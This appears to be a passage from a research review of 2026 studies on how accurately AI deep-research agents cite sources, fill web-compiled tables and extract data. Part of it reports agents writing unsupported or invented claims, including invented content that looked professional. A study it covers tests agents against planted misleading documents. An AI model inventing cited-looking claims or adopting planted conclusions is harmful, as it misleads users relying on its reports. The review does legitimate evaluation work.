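| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
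| OSS-120B (open model) | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

The gap between the last two columns matters most to readers. About 6 in 100 of GPT-5.4's citations led to a page on the wrong topic, which is easy to notice. Another 46 led to a page on the right topic that did not support the sentence citing it. A reader who checks only the page's topic would miss most of these failures.

Onweller and colleagues also argue that models that give more citations get a smaller share of them right. GPT-5 Mini had the most cited statements, 1,272, and the lowest rate of support among the leading models. But it is also a small, cheap model, which could explain both its low score and why it was less selective about what it cited. Rao and colleagues found that models that returned more links also tended to have a higher share that did not open, though there were exceptions. GPT-5.1 returned far more links per question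 than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but had a slightly lower failure rate.

### How the method affects the result

Several of the PwC team's choices lower the support figures. One is that the software applies a link at the end of a passage to every earlier sentence in the passage without its own link. Suppose a paragraph has three sentences, saying that bus use in a city fell in 2020, that remote work was probably the reason, and that bus use recovered in 2024, with one link at the end. The judge checks all three sentences against the linked page. If the page contains only passenger numbers, the sentence about remote work fails, although it may have been the model's own comment.

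This rule is defensible because people often put one citation at the end of a paragraph, and a reader would reasonably assume that it covers the whole paragraph. The rule gives a lower figure than checking only the sentence beside the link.

The software also checks each link separately. A sentence comparing the populations of France and Spain, with one link for each country, is likely to fail twice because neither page has both numbers. Under Liu and colleagues' measure of citation recall, a sentence passes if its links support it together. Separate checking therefore penalizes the synthesis that people want from a research report.

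A third choice that lowers measured support is to fail a claim whenever the judge is uncertain about it. Some of those claims would pass if a person read the page carefully. It is impossible to say how many, because the paper gives the same failing score to claims that are uncertain, absent from the page or contradicted by it.

Cutting pages short could have distorted the results more, because any fact after the cutoff would seem to be missing. Onweller and colleagues mention the 5,000-character limit only for the topic test. For the support test, they say the judge used the retrieved content and state no limit. If they applied the same limit there, the support figures are too low, perhaps by a lot for long pages. If they did not, the limit affects only the topic scores and probably lowers them slightly.

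The judge could also be too lenient, because it passes a claim if the page supports it or is merely "consistent" with it, and a page can be consistent with a claim that it never makes. The researchers adjusted the judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand, but they don't report how often it agreed with people, so readers can't tell how often it was too strict or too lenient.

The reported shares of supported claims are more likely to be too low than too high. In the health audit of Google's overviews, correcting for an overly strict judge raised the figure by about ten points. Even with a correction of that size, about a third or more of the claims from most of the PwC team's leading models would still be unsupported.

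The comparison may also cover fewer questions than it seems to. The paper gives the share of questions for which each model produced a report with valid citations, and several of these shares, such as 83.3% and 96.7%, are impossible with 130 questions but possible with 30. If each model answered only 30, the differences of a few points between neighboring models in the table mean little. The 18-point difference between Claude Opus 4.5 and the best GPT model, GPT-5.2 at 58.8%, is less likely to be chance.

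### Does more searching help?

Onweller and colleagues varied how many tool calls (single uses of an outside tool, such as running a search) two models could make. As the number of calls rose, the cited sources gave less support to the models' claims, though scores for working links and relevant topics stayed above 92% at every setting.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: claims supported | Claude Opus 4.6: claims supported |
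|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

GPT-5.4 fell by 62 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.6 by 22. The paper reports an average drop of "approximately 42%", but this is the average of those two figures, so it is also in percentage points. Relative to their starting levels, GPT-5.4 lost 79% of its support and Claude 28%, an average of 53%.

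The two models declined differently. More than half of GPT-5.4's drop in accuracy came between two and ten calls. Its accuracy then changed little up to 100 calls and dropped again at 150. Claude's accuracy declined more gradually and was almost level after 50. So there is no general rule that each extra search lowers accuracy by a fixed amount, and the researchers tested only two models.

The researchers also don't report how many claims they judged at each setting. GPT-5.4's 78.6% with two calls could come from as few as 14 claims, and Claude's results at 50 and 70 calls could come from samples of 49 and 47. If they judged 40 of Claude's claims at each end of the test, its 22-point drop would have a margin of error of about 20 points either way. But Claude's score fell steadily across the settings, which makes chance a less likely explanation than that margin suggests. GPT-5.4's score fell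 too far for chance to explain, even if its true starting score was closer to 50%.

The researchers attribute the decline to information overload, where a model that has read more pages mixes up which page a claim came from. That is plausible, but their scoring could also explain part of the decline. An agent that has read many pages can write more sentences that combine them, and the scoring counts those sentences as failures because it checks each link separately. Longer reports may also have more passages with only one link at the end. A test that let several links jointly support a sentence would help separate the two explanations.

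A long search is not evidence that a report's citations are well supported. But the test does not show that short searches give better reports overall, since an agent that makes only two calls may miss most of what belongs in the answer.

### Why other studies report different figures

In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues tested public research products through their ordinary web pages on August 27, 2025. They asked 303 questions. More than half were on contested subjects, and these were often slanted, such as why alternative energy cannot replace fossil fuels. For each report, their software made two grids with a row for every statement and a column for every source. One grid showed which sources each statement cited, and in the other an AI judge marked which sources supported it.

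Comparing the grids gives two measures. *Citation accuracy* is the share of citations whose page supports the statement. *Citation thoroughness* is the share of all the available support that the report cites. In the worked example, four of the seven citations are right, so accuracy is 57%. The judge finds ten cases in which a listed source supports a statement, and the report cites four of them, so thoroughness is 40%.

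The paper summarizes citation accuracy as ranging from 40% to 80%. GPT-5's deep research mode scored 79%, You.com's 72%, Copilot's 62% and Perplexity's 58%. The paper's table and text disagree on Gemini's score, with one giving 50% and the other 40%. A second You.com research product scored 39%.

GPT-5's 79% is far above the 39–59% that the PwC team found for later models in the same family. DeepTRACE tested OpenAI's finished product rather than a model in a shared agent. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also excluded the roughly 15% of pages that their software could not open. If the same share of GPT-5's citations led to such pages and all of them counted as failures, its 79% would fall to about 67%. Their measure also covers only statements with their own citation, so a link at the end of a paragraph does not have to support the whole paragraph.

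The verdicts of the judge in DeepTRACE correlated only moderately with human ones, at 0.62 on 100 checks. The paper's other headline result, that up to 97.5% of relevant statements have no support from any listed source, needs more caution. For three of the seven systems in its main table, the share of statements that are relevant and the share of relevant statements that lack support add up to exactly 100%. These shares measure different things and should not add up like that, so there may be a mistake in the calculation. The citation accuracy figures do not show the same pattern.

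*LiveResearchBench* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2025) reports errors per report rather than percentages. An AI judge with web access checked three of the strongest systems from a wider comparison on the two kinds of task that needed the most searching. GPT-5's market analyses averaged 11.1 broken links, 10.1 links to irrelevant pages and 43.8 unsupported claims. On tasks that required gathering many facts, its averages were 4.2, 1.7 and 13.3 respectively. Open Deep Research, an open-source system that ran on GPT-5, made the most errors in market analyses, averaging 91.9 per report.

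Those numbers seem alarming partly because of how Wang and colleagues count errors. A claim with five links counts as five errors if none of the pages supports it, while a broken link counts as only one, however many claims depend on it. Their published comparison also omits the number of citations per report, so a long report with 500 sound citations and 65 errors would look worse than a short one with 20 errors and no sound citations. The types of error do rank in the same order as in the PwC results, and unsupported claims made up at least 65% of the errors for every system and task.

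*DRACO* (2026), a benchmark created by the AI search company Perplexity, instead scores reports against a list of criteria. Its 100 tasks come from real requests to Perplexity's research agent, chosen from cases where users had been unhappy with a response. Experts wrote about 39 criteria for each task, and roughly five of these concern citations to primary documents, such as a company's annual report. A report's score is the total weight of the criteria it meets, minus any penalties, as a percentage of the highest possible total.

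Perplexity's own agent got the best citation score, 65%, when it ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini's agent scored 52% and OpenAI's o3 agent 46%. A report can lose citation points for citing a newspaper article that fully supports its claim if the experts wanted the original document, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that 35% of claims lacked support.

DRACO also shows how much scores can depend on the judge. Perplexity's best system scored 70.5% overall with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, 75.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 50.4% with GPT-5.2. The top four systems stayed in the same order under all three judges, so DRACO is better evidence of how those systems rank than of how good each one is. Perplexity had an interest in that order, but its researchers sent a task back for revision whenever Perplexity's agent scored above 90% on it, which made the test harder for their own product.

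| Study | What the figure measures | Systems | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onweller and colleagues | Sentence and link pairs that pass the support test | 11 leading models in a shared agent, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 39–77% |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | Citations that support their statement, leaving out pages that did not open | Public research products, August 2025 | 40–80% |
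| *DRACO* | Weighted score for citing the right primary documents | Research agents and Claude models with search | 42–65% |
| Wang and colleagues | Citation errors per report | GPT-5, Grok-4 Deep Research, Open Deep Research | 19–92 errors |

The percentages in the first three rows measure different things, so their similarity is partly a coincidence. Citation accuracy is higher on another benchmark, DeepResearch Bench, ranging from 78% for OpenAI's agent to 94% for Claude with search, according to Rao and colleagues. They point out that this benchmark assumes the cited pages can be opened. The PwC team took some of their questions from DeepResearch Bench and got much lower scores, so difficult questions alone can't explain the disagreement.

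The newest models in these tests include GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the results may not hold for models released later in 2026. A newer model may well cite better, but readers can't assume so from its version number, because the tests don't show steady progress from one version to the next. In the PwC comparison, support rose from 52% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 59% for Sonnet 4.6, but fell from 77% to 54% between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and from 59% to 48% between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

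## How accurate are tables of facts compiled from the web?

In tests from 2026, the best AI systems got roughly 75–80% of a table's cells right but only a little more than half of its rows. In the one recent test that scored whole tables, about four in five contained an error. One wrong cell makes the whole row wrong, so tables with many columns are less reliable than their cell accuracy suggests.

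### The first WideSearch results

In WideSearch, the benchmark of 200 table requests, a system must find every row and fill in every cell. The individual facts are usually easy to find, but the average English task has about 940 cells and the average Chinese task about 2,000. People needed 2.3 hours and 44 web pages per task on average.

To grade a table, software matches its rows to those in the reference answer using a key column, such as the date in the list of Taylor Swift concerts, and then compares the cells. It applies fixed rules to dates and numbers, and uses a language model to check whether two versions of a venue's name refer to the same place. The software agreed with human graders about 98% of the time, so grading mistakes probably have little effect on the cell scores.

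Wong and colleagues published the first results in 2025. In the systems marked "team", a main agent divides the task among several others.

| System | Cell F1 | Row F1 | Whole tables right |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3, team | 57.3% | 37.8% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's own web search | 59.1% | 36.6% | 4.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, team | 62.2% | 38.5% | 3.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1, single agent | 41.3% | 20.7% | 0.4% |
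| People working alone | 82.4% | 69.2% | 20.0% |

The people could use any tools, including AI assistants, and take as long as they wanted. They covered only 20 tasks in total, so their 20% amounts to four tables.

Repeated attempts raised the cell score much more than the whole-table score. When the AI model Kimi K2 tried every task 128 times and the researchers kept its best attempt at each, cell F1 reached nearly 80%, but fewer than 20% of tables were completely right. Users couldn't match this by repeating a request, because they would need the reference answer to pick the best attempt.

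### Scores in 2026

Newer systems do much better. *SearchOS-V1* (July 2026) describes a system that reached a cell F1 of 80.3% and a row F1 of 56.5% on WideSearch. *WEB$HELL* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) reports a cell F1 of 78.2% with the model GPT-5.6 Luna. Neither paper gives a whole-table score for WideSearch, so it is unclear how far that score has risen from 5.1% in 2025.

The SearchOS figures are the best of three runs on each question, so they overstate how well a typical run does. In the 2025 tests, taking the best of four runs raised Claude Sonnet 4's cell F1 from 62.2% to 73.1%.

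The software around a model also affects accuracy. Kim and colleagues gave the same model four different ways of searching and reading web pages, and its cell F1 ranged from 66.0% to 78.2%. One product's score is therefore weak evidence of how accurate another product that uses the same model will be.

The most detailed recent results come from *Ko-WideSearch* (Jeong, 2026), a Korean version of the benchmark. It tested 20 models on 228 tables in June 2026. One task is to list every low-cost airline flying in Korea, with its parent company, launch year, main hub and current fleet size. There are nine airlines, and their fleet sizes are usually on different pages from their names.

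| Model | Finding the right rows (F1) | Cells in those rows | Row F1 | Whole tables right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.8% | 74.3% | 53.7% | 19.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.1% | 75.5% | 52.9% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.2% | 65.6% | 45.9% | 14.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (open model) | 80.4% | 63.9% | 45.0% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 82.3% | 55.9% | 33.3% | 5.7% |

The first column, which Jeong calls "Item-F1", measures only whether the model listed the right airlines, not whether it got their details right. It is easy to misread because Wong and colleagues use the same name for their cell score. GPT-5.5's cell score is 74.3%, not 92.8%.

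The leading models found most of the rows but often failed to fill them in correctly. Claude Opus 4.7, which scored about the same as Opus 4.8, got the list of rows substantially wrong in 18% of tasks. In another 66%, the list was right or nearly right, but the table still had an error. The remaining 16% of its tables were perfect. Free-text cells were the least accurate, and dates and names were the most accurate.

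Strict grading explains little of this. Jeong rescored nine models using a language model that gave credit for different spellings and equivalent place names, and no model's row F1 rose by more than 4.9 points. The reference tables are a bigger uncertainty, because AI agents built them. Other agents listed the rows and looked up the attributes again, and a native speaker checked a sample. Jeong dropped any column on which the two lookups disagreed. This makes the reference answers more trustworthy, but it also removes some of the disputed or fast-changing facts that a real request might include.

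### Wider tables, more searching and more spending

Jeong divided the tables into three levels of difficulty. Easy tables typically have three columns and a simple list of rows. Hard ones typically have seven columns and a row for every combination of two things, such as each of 17 provinces in each of two elections. Row F1 fell from 58.9% on easy tables to 48.1% on hard ones for GPT-5.5, and from 42.6% to 18.8% for GPT-5.4 mini. The models found the right rows about as often on hard tables, so the extra errors came from filling in the cells.

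Longer tables were no less accurate row by row. Across all the models, row F1 was about 35% both for tables with 8–15 rows and for those with more than 30. Many of the long tables cover sports seasons, which websites list systematically, so this result might not hold for a long list that nobody has already compiled.

The models that searched most did badly. Qwen3.6-35B averaged 66 tool calls per table and had a row F1 of 16%, while Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 26 calls and scored 53%. But this compares different models, and Qwen returned a table that the software could read in only 39% of tasks, so it would have scored poorly however much it searched.

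Comparisons within one model are more informative, and suggest that extra searching can help a little. In the 2025 WideSearch tests, o3 ran about twice as many searches when it worked as a team of agents instead of a single agent, and its row F1 rose from 34.0% to 37.8%. The division of labor may account for some of that gain. Directing searches better may help more than running more of them. SearchOS gave its agents stored instructions for searching and for using particular websites, and row F1 rose by 3.4 points while the number of searches fell by 39%.

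Spending more bought some accuracy, but nowhere near a complete table. GPT-5.5 cost about $0.87 per table, compared with $0.23 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and its row F1 was nine points higher. (Jeong describes the extra cost as roughly tenfold, but these prices differ by a factor of less than four.)

### Wrong cells or missing rows?

Precision and recall can show whether a system mostly leaves rows out or mostly gets them wrong. If the complete table had 100 rows, SearchOS's row precision of 59.0% and recall of 55.8% would mean that it listed about 95 rows, of which about 56 were right and 39 had at least one error.

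| System | Fully correct rows | Listed rows with an error | Shortfall in rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, single agent (2025) | 19 | 48 | 33 |
| OpenAI o3, team (2025) | 36 | 47 | 17 |
| ReAct, a simple single agent (2026) | 49 | 35 | 16 |
| SearchOS (2026) | 56 | 39 | 5 |

These are estimates, because the published figures are averages over many tables. The number of missing rows may also be larger than the shortfall. Some of the listed rows may not belong in the table, and for each of those, one more correct row is missing.

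Every cell in a row that doesn't belong counts as wrong, and only 16% of the cells SearchOS listed were wrong. So at most about 15 of its 39 faulty rows could be rows that don't belong, and the other 24 or more were real entries with a mistake in them. Between 5 and 20 rows would then be missing. For this system, wrong cells in real rows are probably the larger problem.

In 2025, Wong and colleagues called low recall, or missing entries, the main bottleneck. SearchOS scores 9.5 points higher than the simpler ReAct agent on cell recall, but only one point higher on precision. It marks each cell in the table as filled, missing, uncertain or unreachable, and sends agents to fill the gaps. But it tracks only the rows it has already discovered, so a table with no blank cells can still be missing rows.

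### From cell accuracy to row accuracy

If each cell is right with probability *p*, and errors in different cells are independent, the chance that a row of *k* cells is entirely right is:

P(row is right) = *p*<sup>*k*</sup>

With 95% of cells right and ten cells per row, this gives 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60%.

| Cells right | Row of 3 cells | Row of 5 cells | Row of 10 cells | Row of 20 cells |
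|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 97% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

The chance of at least one error grows with the number of cells in a table, as it does with the number of claims in one of Google's overviews. A 940-cell table would have an even chance of being entirely correct only if each cell had a 99.93% chance of being right.

Errors are rarely independent, though. A table with 100 rows and ten columns might have 50 wrong cells out of 1,000. If the errors are scattered at random, about 60 rows have no errors, as the formula predicts. If the errors fill five rows, the other 95 have none. If each error falls in a different row, only 50 rows have none.

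Errors with a shared cause can fall in the same row or the same column. An agent that confuses two universities with similar names may get the fees, deadline and entry requirements all wrong, but only one row is affected. If the agent misunderstands what "minimum GPA" means, it may make errors throughout that column, each affecting a different row.

In web tables, errors seem mostly to cluster in the same rows. The typical WideSearch table has six columns, according to Jeong. SearchOS got 83.9% of its listed cells right, so the formula predicts that 35% of its listed rows would be fully correct, but 59.0% were. For the o3 team in 2025, the formula predicts 9%, but the actual figure was 44%. Some of the difference arises because errors also cluster in the hardest tables. A reader who has estimated cell accuracy from a sample should therefore treat the formula as a rough guide and also count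 the fully correct rows in the sample.

Putting F1 scores into the formula is also a mistake, because F1 is not the probability that a cell is right. Suppose a ten-column table has no wrong cells but lacks half the rows. Its precision is 100% and its recall is 50%, so F1 is 67% for both cells and rows. With 67% as *p*, the formula predicts that 2% of the table's rows are right, when all of them are. Precision is a better choice for *p*.

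### Extraction from a document already in hand

Some studies give the model the document, so it doesn't have to search. These studies test the formula more cleanly and show how many errors the model still makes when it has the right document.

In *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*, Goh and Mueller (2026) asked five models to fill in set fields from short texts and tables. Both work at Cleanlab, which makes software for detecting errors in this kind of output. They built or corrected the reference answers themselves after finding major mistakes in existing benchmarks. The table shows GPT-5's results beside the formula's predictions.

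| Material | Fields per document | Fields right | Documents fully right, predicted | Documents fully right, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial texts | 7 | 94.9% | 69% | 70% |
| Personal data | 56 | 97.9% | 30% | 46% |
| Insurance claims | 4 | 76.7% | 35% | 30% |
| Statistics about data tables | 7 | 95.6% | 73% | 76% |

For the financial texts, the formula's prediction was within two percentage points of the actual figure for all five models. For personal data, it was too low for all five, so the errors must have been concentrated in some of the documents. One possible reason is that a single mistake can make two fields wrong. If a model puts a street number in the wrong field, that field is filled when it should be blank, and the correct field is left blank. The insurance result is below the prediction, but judging by the percentages, there were probably only 30 claims, so the gap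 amounts to one or two documents.

Blank fields also raise the 97.9% figure for personal data. No single text contains all 56 kinds of personal information, and a model gets credit for leaving a field empty when the information isn't there.

Blank fields affect another result in the same way. *HUGO-CS* (Price, Miller and colleagues, 2026) collected results on cold spraying, which builds or repairs metal parts by firing metal powder at them at supersonic speed. OpenAI's o4-mini extracted up to 144 fields per experiment from scientific papers. It took 2.4 minutes per paper, compared with 91 for a person.

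The researchers then tested the model by extracting the data from 20 papers by hand, and 94.55% of the model's fields matched theirs. When they left out the empty fields, precision was 84.95% and recall was 79.07%. Even a 94.55% match rate implies about eight mismatched fields in every 144-field record. Some of those mismatches are harmless, since the model often wrote summaries in optional fields that people had left blank.

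Many of the other errors were in how the model grouped facts into records. It extracted 77 experiments, of which 69 matched one of the 80 in the hand-made list. One paper reported strength and hardness for six experiments, and the model turned them into 12 records, six with only strength and six with only hardness. The numbers were correct, but a researcher couldn't use those records to study how strength relates to hardness. In another case, the model counted results that the paper only quoted from earlier work.

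The model worked from extracted text, so it also missed data that appeared only in figures. Test specimen dimensions are often shown only in a diagram, and the model got just 61–74% of them right. Price and colleagues drew the 20 papers from those their software had not flagged as likely to contain errors, so accuracy would probably be lower on unscreened papers.

Models also have trouble keeping to a required format when the output is long. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) gave six models 35 PDF documents and asked for the data in a strict computer-readable format. Only 51% of the attempts produced valid output. In those, 72.9% of fields were right, which probably overstates the models' accuracy because easier tasks were more likely to produce valid output. But scoring by field is also stricter than scoring by table cell, because an entire list, such as a paper's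 references, can count as one field.

No model produced valid output for any of the seven company financial reports, which required 369 fields each. Yet on loan agreements that averaged 137 pages and required only 13 fields, the GPT and Gemini models got 81–87% of fields right. The two Claude models scored zero on the loan agreements because their service accepted at most 100 pages. Ferguson and colleagues conclude that the amount a model has to write matters more than the amount it has to read.

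Of the 103 invalid outputs, 31 had a stray comma that made the file unreadable to strict software, and 20 came from the page limit. Neither problem had to do with understanding the document. A user would immediately notice an unreadable file or an empty response, but could much more easily miss a wrong number in a neat table.

### Finding pages and reading them

These studies show that models make many errors even when they have the right document. We can't simply subtract their error rates from those for web tables, because the documents and fields are so different. In a closer comparison from Jeong's results, GPT-5.5's row F1 was 75.1% on tables whose facts were all on one page and 50.8% on tables that needed several pages.

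All 27 single-page tables were in the easy group, which could explain some of that gap. But GPT-5.5 averaged 58.9% on all 116 easy tables, so it must have scored about 54% on the easy ones that needed several pages. Even among easy tables, then, it scored 21 points lower when it needed more than one page. Gathering facts from several pages seems to cause many errors, although GPT-5.5 lost about a quarter of the row score even when one page had everything.

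A model can also fail at both finding and reading a source. For the table of civil engineering programs, Gemini 2.5 Pro searched for Harvard's minimum GPA and entered 3.0 out of 4.0, which it had copied accurately from the University of Houston's website.

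## Where do the errors come from, and which facts are most at risk?

In one deep research system, 85% of the unsupported sentences in finished reports went wrong at the last step, when the coordinating agent wrote the text. Wrong answers to hard questions more often begin with a misreading of the question. Numbers are the best-studied kind of fact at risk. Models usually copy the digits correctly but may attach them to the wrong company, period or unit.

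### Tracing an unsupported sentence to its origin

Hirsch and colleagues used recorded runs of 20 research tasks to trace errors through three open-source systems, from the orchestrator back to the researcher and searcher agents that supply it. For each sentence that its cited pages did not support, an AI judge compared the orchestrator's text with the notes it had received. If the orchestrator had made a mistake, the tracing stopped there. If it had repeated its notes faithfully and kept their citations, the judge checked the agent that wrote the notes in the same way, and continued back until it found a mistake or reached a web page.

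The judge sorted the mistakes into four types.

| Type | What the agent did | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Wrote something its inputs did not support | Described a Japanese study of what consumers would pay for food safety, with details that were in none of its notes |
| Uncited input reliance | Used a note that had no citation | Explained how an investment model can show which market variables it relies on, from a note with no source |
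| Uncited output | Used a cited note but dropped the citation | Repeated Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 plan to keep most of its major holdings, without the link to the shareholder letter |
| Insufficient citations | Cited only some of the pages behind a sentence | Wrote that a $1 billion investment by PwC was about 0.5% of its annual fee income, and cited a press release that gives only the $1 billion |

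A hallucination in this sense can be true. The page cited for the Japanese study discusses some of the added details, so they may have come from the model's training data.

In AI-Q, a system from the chipmaker Nvidia, 84.7% of the errors in final reports arose at the orchestrator. About 30% of those were hallucinations and the rest were citation mistakes. In MS-Agent, 52.6% of errors arose at the orchestrator, and in TrajectoryKit all of them did. TrajectoryKit runs a small model at every step, and 95% of its errors were hallucinations. The strength of the model may therefore matter more than how the system divides the work, but nobody has tested this by swapping the models.

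The judge sampled sentences from each of AI-Q's agents and found mistakes in 71% of the researchers' sentences and 31% of the orchestrator's. Many of the researchers' notes never reach the report, which explains some of the difference. The tracing method also attributes more errors to the orchestrator, because it starts there and stops at the first mistake it finds. If a researcher invents a statistic and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the error counts as the orchestrator's. So the 84.7% measures how often the last step added a fault, and some of those sentences may already have had faults.

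The judge's labels matched the human graders' labels for 38 of 50 test sentences, so the exact shares are uncertain. The analysis also left out table cells.

Hirsch and colleagues then made two changes to AI-Q, one at a time, and ran it on 50 tasks. The first replaced the researchers' notes with excerpts from the web pages themselves. The second added an instruction not to use information without a citation. Citation recall (the share of supported claims) rose from 64.5% to 69.7% with the excerpts and to 69.6% with the instruction. This is a gain of about five percentage points, not the 5% that Hirsch and colleagues report. Each figure has a standard error of three to four points, so chance could account for much of the gain.

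### Misread questions and ignored conditions

This kind of tracing can't detect a report that answers the wrong question with well-cited facts. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) checked the planning as well as the writing by reconstructing the visible steps of six agents, from Gemini, OpenAI, Perplexity, Qwen, Grok and Salesforce, on 100 questions. They chose 75 because two other agents had hallucinated badly on them, and altered the other 25 so that they had no answer. The error rates are therefore higher than we would expect for ordinary requests.

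In the planning, fewer than 4% of the agents' steps misread the question. But the agents ignored a larger share of its conditions, from 4% for OpenAI's agent to 28% for Salesforce's. An agent might search for jobs, for example, and overlook that the user wanted only full-time ones. (Grok's planning was not visible.)

When the agents summarized, 10–15% of their claims had no support in anything they had retrieved, and another 7–21% cited the wrong page. Perplexity's agent had the lowest rate of unsupported claims and OpenAI's had the lowest rate of wrong citations, but for each of them the two errors together affected about 22% of claims. We can't compare these rates directly with those for planning, which are percentages of steps or conditions rather than claims.

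Early mistakes can lead to others. In the runs by Gemini's and OpenAI's agents, more than 57% of the errors that set off later ones came in the first third of the run. The agents also made less use of what they found late in a run. Zhan and colleagues grouped similar passages and found that, even among the most relevant quarter of the material, the agents ignored 84% of the small groups and 74% of the large ones. So a report may be more likely to omit a detail that appears on only one or two pages than one that many sites repeat.

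Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EMBERS*, found that misread questions mattered much more. They examined 384 wrong answers from three research agents by hand and looked for the earliest mistake that the agent never corrected. In 65.6% of cases, the agent made that mistake when breaking the question into smaller ones. One question asked about female athletes at an Olympics connected with the main cauldron of the 1984 Los Angeles Games. It referred to the 1932 Games, but the agent assumed a date after 1984, so even a perfect search would have found the wrong athletes.

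Another 24.2% of the wrong answers came from errors in the search, and 10.2% from errors in the final reasoning, which were often simple. For example, when a question asked for the sum of the years of John Lennon's birth and death, an agent might add up the digits of those years instead.

*How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025), by the phone maker OPPO's AI team, classified a wider range of problems. Five AI models and a group of human experts sorted the failures in about 1,000 reports into 14 types. The most common was invented content that looked professional, at 18.95%, followed by gathering too little information, at 16.30%. Failing to cross-check important or conflicting information accounted for 8.72%. These percentages are shares of all failures, not of all reports or claims. The team calls the inventions "strategic", but a finished report can't show that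 a model intended to deceive. The agents date from 2025, and newer ones may fail in different proportions.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Planning | Searching and note-taking | Writing or final reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *EMBERS* | Wrong answers, by earliest uncorrected mistake | 65.6% | 24.2% | 10.2% |
| OPPO's team | All kinds of failure in long reports | 28.1% | 33.1% | 38.8% |
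| Hirsch and colleagues | Unsupported sentences in AI-Q's reports, traced backward | Not counted | 15.2% | 84.7% |

Much of the disagreement comes from how the studies assign blame for an error. *EMBERS* counts the earliest mistake as the cause, while Hirsch and colleagues count the latest, so the same faulty sentence could be a planning error in one study and a writing error in the other. The *EMBERS* questions were also puzzles with indirect clues that an agent could easily misread, such as "a lake in California that expanded around 1966". Writing errors are probably the bigger problem for plainly worded requests, while planning errors probably matter more when a request has several conditions or describes something without naming it.

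### Errors that start on the web

A system can also copy a page accurately and still be wrong because the page is wrong. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how often research agents adopt a false conclusion from a single misleading document. They ran 100 research tasks on two open-source agents, each with three different models, and added the misleading documents to the agents' private search results, not to the public web. No report reached the false conclusions without these documents, but when one was added, an average of 54.7% of reports endorsed its conclusion rather than just mentioning it. Adding up to five documents raised the average only to about 60%.

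In a separate test with the study's default of three misleading documents, agents adopted the documents' conclusion far more often when the documents arrived just before the writing, probably because no research remained that could contradict them. They did so in 85.5% of reports, compared with 44.2% when the documents arrived during the research and 40.5% when they were there from the start.

This need not conflict with the finding that agents neglect what they find late. Zhan and colleagues measured which search results an agent used over a whole run, while Zhu and colleagues showed the agent misleading documents just as it began to write.

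The 54.7% comes from an experiment that made sure a misleading document was available, so it is not the share of real reports with false conclusions, which is unknown. The researchers kept only documents that all five AI models recognized as misleading when they checked them separately, so this result does not show that models can spot misleading pages in general. But it does suggest that agents sometimes accept claims they could have found to be false by checking.

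Errors can also arise when a page changes after a system first reads it, because some AI search services answer from stored copies. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) tested 90 public pages. For 20 of them, the answer was out of date, although a request that forced a fresh download returned the current text. For three other pages, only the ordinary request matched the current text, so a few of the 20 errors may have causes other than an old copy.

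Sometimes the right page exists but the agent can't read it. Inaccessible or badly extracted pages were the earliest uncorrected problem in 11.2% of the wrong answers in *EMBERS*.

### The facts most at risk

Some of the best evidence on particular kinds of fact comes from finance, because researchers can compare each claim with a company's official filings. *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 540 questions about such filings. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (Luo, Gong and colleagues, 2026) checked 77,272 claims in 1,440 memos written by four AI systems. Both studies gave the systems the documents, so error rates could be quite different on the open web.

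In the table, "measured" means that researchers counted the error, though not always in reports compiled from the web.

| Fact | How it goes wrong | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers and units | The digits are right but belong to another company, period or unit | A JPMorgan filing gives $542, and Claude reported "$0.54 million" | Measured: 68–82% of each model's failing claims in *NumTrace* |
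| Dates and values that change | The system reads an old copy, or gives a value from the wrong date | DeepSeek gave a debt figure from Microsoft's first-quarter report as the year-end figure | Measured for old copies: 20 of 90 pages in *Fetch, Read, Reuse* |
| Similar names | The system uses a page about a different person, place or organization | Gemini entered the University of Houston's minimum GPA for Harvard | Examples only; how often it happens is reasoning |
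| Facts merged from several pages | A summary loses track of which page each fact came from | A report took figures on central bank reserves from one World Bank document and cited another | Measured: mistakes in 62.0% of AI-Q's multi-page summaries, against 3.8% of its single-page excerpts, in Hirsch and colleagues' study |
| Exact quotations | The model paraphrases or picks the wrong lines | A user asks for one passage and gets words from elsewhere on the page | Observed, but no rate; the level of risk is reasoning |
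| "Not found" entries | The system misses a fact that is there | A memo called Home Depot's comparable sales growth "not disclosed", but the earnings release gives 0.8% | Measured: 132 false statements of this kind by one system in Luo and colleagues' study |
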